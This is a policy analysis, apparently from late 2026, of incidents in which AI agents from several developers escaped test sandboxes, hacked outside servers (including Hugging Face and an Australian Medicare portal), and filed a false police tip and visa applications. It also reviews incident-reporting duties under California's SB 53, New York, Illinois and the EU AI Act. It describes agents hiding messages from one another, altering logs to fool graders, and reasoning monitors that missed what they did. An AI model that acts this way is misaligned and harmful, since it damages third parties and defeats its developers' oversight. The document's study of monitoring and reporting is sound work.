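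Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (about 2%) to Claude for review. This turned up nothing else as serious. Anthropic looked for milder cases only after that, and most of those it published on October 9 came from its transcript review.

Besides the visa forms and the police tip, Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model that exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it, and others that used access tokens to get public data that normally carries a fee. Anthropic regards all the October cases as much less serious than the break-ins. That may be right, but the difference also helps to explain why they took so long to find, since the company was looking for break-ins. The 19 visa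 applications from August 2025 went undiscovered for about 13 months.

No affected organisation in the table is known to have noticed the AI's activity before the developer did. Philadelphia police learned of the tip from Anthropic and then found it in their records, marked as spam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The public software registry automatically removed another Claude model's malicious package. The spam label and the automatic removal limited the damage, but nobody learned from them that an AI agent was responsible.

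Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since built to monitor tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old incidents, the live ones caught the behaviour reliably. The monitors that review the written reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

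### Failures to detect and decisions to wait

The table below splits each case into the three delays. Where only a month is public, the figures are approximate.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations (oldest incident) | 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 days | 6 to 7 days |
| Anthropic, January incident | 6 to 8 months | Unknown | Up to 2 months |
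| Google, three companies | 2 to 3 months | Unknown | 7 to 8 weeks |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | About 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, visa applications (oldest) | About 13 months | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days |

Most of the delay came from failure to detect the incidents, as with the Philadelphia tip. Faster notice would have helped much more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew about the incident for at least 29 days of the 83-day delay.

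(The usual figure for Medicare is 84 days, which counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time the agent got in early on June 19.)

Google's delay of seven or eight weeks was also a choice. OpenAI held off telling the victim while it finished an inquiry, whereas Google told the three companies and federal authorities at some point but decided that the public didn't need to know.

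The nine days in Philadelphia and the week or more before Anthropic contacted the State Department are harder to classify. Anthropic had to work out which agencies its models had interacted with and what they had done. It also ended the automated test that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It may have spent some of the time preparing one report on all the cases, since the police, the State Department and the public heard within three days of one another, but Philadelphia's police could have acted if Anthropic had phoned them on September 28.

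### The month before the Medicare email

OpenAI had asked its agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, Services Australia's public website of aggregate figures, and found a way to run commands on its server.

OpenAI's security team had documented this by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to Parliament. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in person on September 1, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites Guardian Australia. Either Altman knew and did not mention it or his staff had not told him, and both possibilities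 reflect poorly on how OpenAI escalated the matter. The notice went out at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, to an address where the public can send security tips.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of completing its investigation first. OpenAI had some reason to wait, because a vague early warning can lead a victim's staff to look for the wrong thing, and the company was working through billions of runs.

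But the notice was still unreliable after the extra month. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and officials repeated this to the responsible minister in a submission on September 18. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among what the model had retrieved, in a statement that IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces.

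The Australian government also lost time. Services Australia's staff first saw OpenAI's email during a daily inbox check, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and a weekend followed. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening, more than five days after OpenAI sent the message. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on September 19. The agency had rated it as low impact, and its security chief told a minister's aide that informing the institute could wait until the following week.

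The government may also have caused part of the publication delay. On September 18, the same security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published six other reports of model misbehaviour but left out the Australian case. The company puts cases that affect a third party on what it calls its "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

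OpenAI seems to have changed its practice after that. In late September or early October it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, as The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports. The company credits new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training makes unauthorised contact with the internet.

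### The companies' reasons

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also told the inquiry that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions and should have consulted more people about how to do it.

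Google argued that Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the companies as real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find security flaws and report them to the organisation concerned, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to look for flaws, which these three had not done. Google has not disclosed which version of Gemini was involved, so outsiders can't tell whether it later released the same model to the public.

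Anthropic published within a week of finding its first three incidents, but the speed made its account less accurate. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also mentioned in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at one target, which it had left out of the July statement.

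Both companies' early accounts needed correcting. OpenAI's victim waited a month for an account that was still wrong about credentials, while Anthropic's victims heard within days. Notifying victims promptly and correcting the details later looks clearly better here than waiting, at least when the victim has passwords to change.

### What the governments objected to

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long to inform the government", and said Altman had conceded that its protocols were not good enough. One of Albanese's ministers, Katy Gallagher, acknowledged that the inbox could be handled better. Staff checked it once a day, and it received hoaxes.

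Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Philadelphia's police called the delay "unacceptable" and also wanted stronger safeguards to keep such incidents from affecting city systems without the city's knowledge. The call for safeguards goes beyond faster notice. The city had no part in the test and, without Anthropic's search, would have had no reason to look at the message in its spam.

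NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development, described Anthropic's cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The unit told developers that they must notify affected parties and repair the harm. PJ Media points out that its statement named no penalty for companies that don't.

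### The cases that have not surfaced

These delays cover only incidents that somebody found and made public. They leave out incidents that are still hidden, which makes recent events look quicker to emerge than they are. An event of July 18, 2026 can appear in a list compiled on December 5 only if it came out within 140 days. If a model did something else that day that takes 13 months to find, as the oldest visa applications did, nobody will hear of it until August 2027.

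Some quick detections are probably missing as well, because a developer that stops an agent within minutes may see nothing worth publishing. Long delays also go unrecorded when a company never searches its old transcripts. An average of the figures above would therefore mean very little.

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. Nineteen of Anthropic's 20 visa applications date from August 2025, so if an OpenAI agent had done the same thing that month, the review would miss it.

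## Incident reports required by US state law

A California law requiring incident reports was in force throughout 2026, but none of the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer triggered it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a tougher bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* calls SB 53 a compromise that settled for transparency instead of regulatory control. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original version.

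### Who has to report, and what

The enacted text, California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started training one meant to pass that number. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

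Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). There are four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
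3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

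These thresholds are very high. If a thief copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report it under the weights category unless somebody got hurt. The categories also cover only events, so they leave out decisions like the one OpenAI's on-call team made on June 27, when it saw agents misusing a company server and let the test continue.

### Deadlines and contents

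The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories of incident require that somebody has been harmed or that a catastrophe has happened. If an escaped agent were about to injure someone for the first time, the rule would therefore apply only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

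SB 53 does not define discovery, so it is unclear whether an observation by one research team, like the one at OpenAI on May 26, starts the reporting period. It is also unclear whether a company discovers an incident when it learns the facts or only when its lawyers decide that those facts meet the definition. That decision could take weeks for deception, because someone has to judge whether the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

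The report itself can be very short. Cal OES's reporting system has to ask for at least four things:

- the date of the incident
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model

The list leaves out the model's name, the cause and the people affected. It also leaves out the date of discovery, so the state can't tell from a report whether the developer met the 15-day deadline unless Cal OES asks for that date. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. The reporting rules don't require the developer to tell the victim.

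### What the state does with a report

Cal OES must review the reports that developers file and may review those filed by members of the public. The act gives the office no express power to question a developer, read its logs or order it to fix anything.

Reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot request them. Cal OES and the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. That list does not include the companies an agent has attacked, other AI developers or foreign governments. If OpenAI had reported its Medicare breach to California, these rules would not have authorised the state to warn Australia directly.

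From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The reports may not contain much, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and almost any useful detail about an incident would identify the company.

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

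A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces the same penalty. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promised there to report more than the statute requires, it would be bound by that promise, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

Cal OES may also let developers comply by following a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's, even if the federal scheme doesn't send reports to the state. Hoefer notes that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag incidents to federal officials. If Cal OES accepted that process as equivalent, developers that followed it could stop reporting to the state.

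### Summaries of risk from internal use

When there is no incident to report, the state learns what large frontier developers are doing mainly from their risk summaries. These developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about in writing. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, Cal OES invites developers to submit both these summaries and incident reports confidentially.

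This is the only routine filing under SB 53 that deals with a particular model before its release. A developer doesn't have to publish its transparency report on a model until it makes the model available to outsiders, and sharing the model with an outside evaluator doesn't count. Most of the incidents of 2026 happened before that point, while companies were training and testing their models.

Under this duty, the developer makes the assessment and writes the summary. SB 53 doesn't list what the summary must contain or give the state a right to see the assessment. It also doesn't define "internal use", so a company could argue that testing a model is not using it.

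A summary from OpenAI covering April to June 2026 could have included the forbidden internet access that a research team saw in late May and the port sweep of June 27, but only if its author had known about both and connected them with catastrophic risk. OpenAI's incident leaders had not made that connection even in July, so the summary might well have omitted both events even if its author believed it was accurate.

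The summaries are also exempt from public records requests, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The clause allowing the state to share reports mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries, and the annual report doesn't cover them either. As a result, only a few people at the emergency agency might ever read a candid summary.

### New York and Illinois

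New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same model. Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Representative Daniel Didech wrote Illinois's SB 315, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The New York deadline, fine and start date below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

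| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident, in four categories | Critical safety incident |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Cal OES, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | State authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
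| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

A developer that has to report the same incident in California and New York will have to file in New York 12 days earlier, so from January developers will probably work to New York's deadline. New York has also opened a register of large frontier developers. California's SB 53 doesn't provide for one, so the state has to work out for itself which companies the law covers.

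### The definition applied to the Hugging Face breach

On August 10, 2026, a California legislative committee held a hearing on the breach. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at Cal OES, told the committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The remark does not include his reasoning, but most of it is easy to reconstruct from the definition.

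The categories for stolen weights and for loss of control don't apply because nobody died or was injured. This would be true however complete the loss of control was and however many agents took part. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

The breach does not fit the category for catastrophic harm, because no public account of it describes harm on the required scale. The definition covers a cyberattack that no human is directing, as well as evading the developer's control. But the harm has to come from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

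That leaves deception, which is a much closer call. LawAI, a legal research institute, also found that the other three categories did not apply. It thought the breach might meet one or more elements of this one but was doubtful overall. The category has four elements:

| Element | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents used hidden messages, and models tried to alter outputs and logs to fool OpenAI's automated graders | Their written reasoning was open about what they were doing |
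| To subvert its controls or monitoring | They escaped the sandbox and created administrator accounts | Hacking through a control is not necessarily deceiving anyone, and no reasoning monitors were running |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | ExploitGym tested hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI | It was an evaluation, with safeguards off, that set out to elicit hacking |
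| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents attacked a real company without instruction | The damage was limited, and the act has no test for "materially increased" |

The evidence of deception is fairly strong. Even Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay sceptical of AI doom, accepts that the agents communicated secretly and covered up cheating. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI said in its August technical report that the models' actions were unintended and a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation. That does little to settle whether the incident meets the definition, which depends on what a model did to its developer's controls and not on its ultimate goal.

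OpenAI's own statement about the breach supports reporting it on catastrophic risk grounds. In the statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "work around technical controls" and take dangerous actions that no human directed. A regulator could reasonably have read that as describing materially increased risk.

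So OpenAI had a respectable argument for not reporting, and Cal OES had a respectable argument that it should have. When a definition is this unclear, the developer's reading usually prevails, because the developer makes the first decision and the state may never hear of the event. Here the state knew all about it from the news and still took the narrow view. That will make it harder to argue with the next company that does the same. (All of this assumes that the models involved were above the compute threshold.)

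### Reports received so far

No critical safety incident report, or count of such reports, appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. Cal OES's first annual report can't appear before January, and until then outsiders can't tell whether developers have filed any.

The attorney general learned more by investigating. California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 occasions in testing when its agents escaped its control. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

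SB 53 would not have produced that number. A loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury, so even 80 harmless ones would not be reportable on that basis. The lawsuit relies on older law, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance.

### Models below the compute threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

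If Kaplan counts operations the way the statute does, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models in California. Anthropic itself very likely remains a frontier developer, because one model above the line is enough and "most" suggests that there is at least one. But the main duties attach to the model and not to the company:

| Provision of SB 53 | Which models it covers | Does it cover a Claude model below 10²⁶? |
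|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Frontier models | No, though the act encourages voluntary reports |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Frontier models | No |
| Transparency report at release | Frontier models | No |
| Protection for employees who report a catastrophic danger | Any foundation model | Yes |

If a model below the threshold caused a death, SB 53 would not require its developer to report it. The law would still protect an employee who worked on incident risk and warned the attorney general about the danger. It is odd to protect an employee for reporting what the company may keep quiet, and this looks more like a drafting oversight than a policy.

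The counting rule adds the computing used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to that of the original training run, so a developer can't avoid coverage by splitting one model's training into stages. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations on a base model and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the resulting model is covered because its total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. But two separately trained models at 9 × 10²⁵ each are both exempt, even though together they used 1.8 × 10²⁶. The rule also does not mention the computing that goes into a larger model whose outputs help train a smaller one.

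The act may also not cover incidents during training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, while a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run meant to pass that number. On a literal reading, a model that misbehaves halfway through training is not yet a frontier model, so its developer does not have to report the incident. Courts might read the definition more broadly, since the act also requires developers to manage risks from internal use. The question matters in practice because OpenAI's agents left their first known message on the shared server during a training run.

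Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the developer does the arithmetic and SB 53 does not require it to publish the result. If public estimates are too high, as Kaplan wrote, officials who relied on them would also have believed the law covered more models than it did.

The Legislature expected the definition to become outdated. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to review it by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered. The department can only recommend changes. In the act's findings, the Legislature also anticipated that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day need legislation, but not that leading models would fall below the threshold because developers had learned to train them with less compute.

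A simple fix would be to require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, since the employee provisions already apply that broadly. This would not cover incidents involving other companies' models. In response to New York's new rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that such incidents need independent reporting too. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from device to device) that adapted its strategy as it spread.

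### How much to report, and how fast

SB 53's first three categories roughly match what the Frontier Model Forum recommended in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. The Forum wanted reportable events tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm, with definitions specific enough for every company to apply in the same way. Otherwise, it argued, nobody could compare the companies' reports. The deception category supports the Forum's argument. Its phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is vague, and LawAI could not say for certain whether the category covered the best-known AI incident of the year.

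SB 53's definition is precise, but its threshold may be too high. LawAI called the threshold "an exceptionally high bar" for a basic reporting duty that imposes little burden, and said governments would surely want the information before mass harm occurs. LawAI seems right about the burden, since a report needs only four short entries.

A high reporting threshold also fits poorly with the law's purpose. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks, so that lawmakers neither rush into bad rules nor wait too long. If the threshold mostly requires deaths or injuries, lawmakers will mostly get that evidence after the harm has happened.

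The Forum worries that broad duties would bury serious reports, and OpenAI's 80 losses of control allow a rough check. If each of the Forum's six members reported 80 such cases in a year, Cal OES would receive 480 reports, or about nine a week, which a small team could read. The real number could be much higher, because OpenAI could count only the cases it recognised, and a duty to report every near miss would add more. Still, a duty limited to actual losses of control looks manageable.

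GovAI also wants developers to report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Constantin reports that in August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation, but only for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This change would cover the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the false tip to Philadelphia's police or the visa applications. It would not cover agents that took over OpenAI's own servers unless they also threatened someone else's servers.

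The two sides disagree less about reporting speed than it seems. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report the root cause, so a shorter deadline for the four basic facts it does require would not force the rushed analysis that the Forum fears. To be sure of getting a fuller account later, California would have to require amended reports, which are now optional.

### The November 2026 recommendations

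CalMatters reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

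It recommends wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline, instead of 15 days, for reporting critical safety incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would then get regular information about a company decision, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

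The table shows when a report on the Hugging Face case would have been due under each deadline, if the law had covered the agents' behaviour from the start. The due date depends on which event counts as discovery.

| Discovery | 15 days | 72 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26, a research team sees agents on the internet | June 10 | May 29 | May 28 |
| June 27, responders trace the port sweep | July 12 | June 30 | June 29 |
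| July 5, responders find the server takeover | July 20 | July 8 | July 7 |
| July 19, the alert that led to the discovery of the breach | August 3 | July 22 | July 21 |

The agents entered Hugging Face on July 11. Under a 15-day reporting deadline, only the May sighting would have led to a report before then. Under a 72-hour or 48-hour deadline, the June and July warnings would also have led to reports in time. Most of the benefit comes from cutting the deadline from 15 days to three, and cutting it further to two matters much less. None of these deadlines would help unless the law also covers loss of control that has not yet hurt anyone and makes clear that a sighting by staff counts as discovery.

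An early report would also help only if someone could act on it. Under SB 53, Cal OES could have read a report on June 29 and passed it on. The November report would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but a port sweep inside OpenAI's own network might not have looked like an emergency.

Several of these measures are only proposals, although the governor's press release labels them "NEW". As of December 5, 2026, California's four categories and 15-day deadline remain the law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law."

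## Reporting duties in the EU and other countries

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Union, though it did not have to report it to California. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. (A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name.) The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so Article 55 probably covers many of the Claude models that SB 53 does not cover.

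The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks these providers must address. Providers that put a model on the market before the duties began generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply with them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### What Article 55 requires

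Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Where appropriate, they must also report them to national authorities. The clause, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also covers possible corrective measures but doesn't mention victims.

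An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list is wider than California's. It includes property damage without a billion-dollar minimum, as well as violations of rights, which SB 53 leaves out. But like most of SB 53's categories, it covers incidents only after harm has occurred. DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised many of the terms as vague or undefined.

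Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, break a reporting duty into four elements: someone to report to, a trigger, a period and a consequence for not reporting. Article 55 sets no fixed period, and they argue that a company can never breach a duty that lacks one. This is a little overstated, since a regulator could surely call a month of silence undue delay, though it would have to make that case for every incident.

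### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The fixed periods come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Its safety and security chapter sets four deadlines for an initial report, each counted from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
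|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must also report an incident if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. It has half as long to report a hack as a death, presumably because an authority can still do something about a hack in progress.

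The initial report covers seven things:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. which model was involved
5. the available evidence of the model's role
6. what the company has done or plans to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

This is far more than the four short entries California asks for, but it leaves out the root cause. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution, with a root cause analysis and any related patterns from the company's monitoring, including data on near misses. The Frontier Model Forum's worry about rushed analysis therefore mostly does not apply here.

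Companies keep the documentation for at least five years from the incident or from the date they wrote it, whichever is later. This preserves records of incidents that somebody noticed, but not the transcripts of a test that nobody has looked at yet.

Schwab and colleagues explain that the Code defines a near miss but leaves the provider to judge whether it matters. The provider has to act only if it has reasonable grounds to think the event materially undermines its case for regarding the model's systemic risk as acceptable. It must then update its safety framework or its report on the model, so the AI Office may learn of the near miss without receiving an incident report. OpenAI's May sighting would have reached the Office this way only if someone at the company had judged that it undermined that case.

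### Companies that signed and companies that did not

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Article 55 binds all six companies equally, and signing affects only how a company shows that it complies.

A signatory that reports a hack within the Code's five-day deadline has good evidence that it acted without undue delay. A company that didn't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of complying, so it can set its own deadlines but has to defend them. A signatory that misses a Code deadline hasn't automatically broken the law, but it would struggle to call the delay reasonable after promising to report sooner.

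Both kinds of company face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times California's limit for a single violation.

According to act legal, the Commission has stated that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That statement falls well short of a safe harbour, because it does not stop the Commission from using what the report contains.

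### Whether the Hugging Face breach was a serious incident

The attack probably doesn't count as a "serious incident" on the wording of the Act alone. Fischer and Presta point out that it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure or do clear serious harm to property or fundamental rights.

The property category is the most arguable. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. A lawyer could describe the stolen code and the cost of cleaning the servers as harm to property, but would still have to show that the harm was serious. The rights category might apply if the agents had exposed personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Fischer and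 Presta observe that most of the rogue attacks reported this year did not expose personal data.

The Commission's guidance on general-purpose models counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidance isn't binding, and a court could decide that the Commission had added a category the legislators left out. But OpenAI would have trouble arguing this, because the Code it signed sets a deadline for reporting such breaches.

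OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, so the Code's initial report was due by July 25. But on July 5, responders had already found that someone had taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's own servers. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, and if OpenAI understood that its model was responsible, a report was due by July 10. That earlier deadline might have done more good, but it could have left an authority only a day to act before the agents entered Hugging Face.

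### The argument over testing

The AI Act may not apply to a model still in testing. The Next Web argues that Article 55's duties apply only once a company places a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the hacking. Article 2(8) of the Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release. Some lawyers therefore think the law does not cover these incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

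A Commission official quoted in the same article partly agreed. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes some sense, since laboratory work is exempt on the assumption that it stays in the laboratory. It is harder to reconcile with the text, under which the rules depend on whether the company has released the model, because a company whose model escapes has not released it.

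The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing their models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not need to prove that the breach was a serious incident. It could examine what OpenAI knew about the risk in May and June, so the case would cover the company's decisions as well as the agents' actions. OpenAI could still argue that the duty does not apply to a model that never reached the market.

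The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned none. The agents were working on the real internet, but I wouldn't expect that alone to win a case.

The exemption is also limited to work done before release. The same test included GPT-5.6 Sol, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes only the other model as unreleased. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe, its tests of Sol were no longer pre-release work. Anthropic may have an even weaker claim to the exemption, because Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models involved in its incidents, is part of its commercial product line.

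If testing is exempt regardless of what happens during it, most of the incidents of 2026 fall outside the EU's reporting duty. Under the official's reading, the duty begins only when an agent escapes and affects the EU market, so an authority would still not hear about warnings inside the company. GovAI's proposal to name training, evaluation and internal use in the law would settle the question.

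### From briefings to a possible investigation

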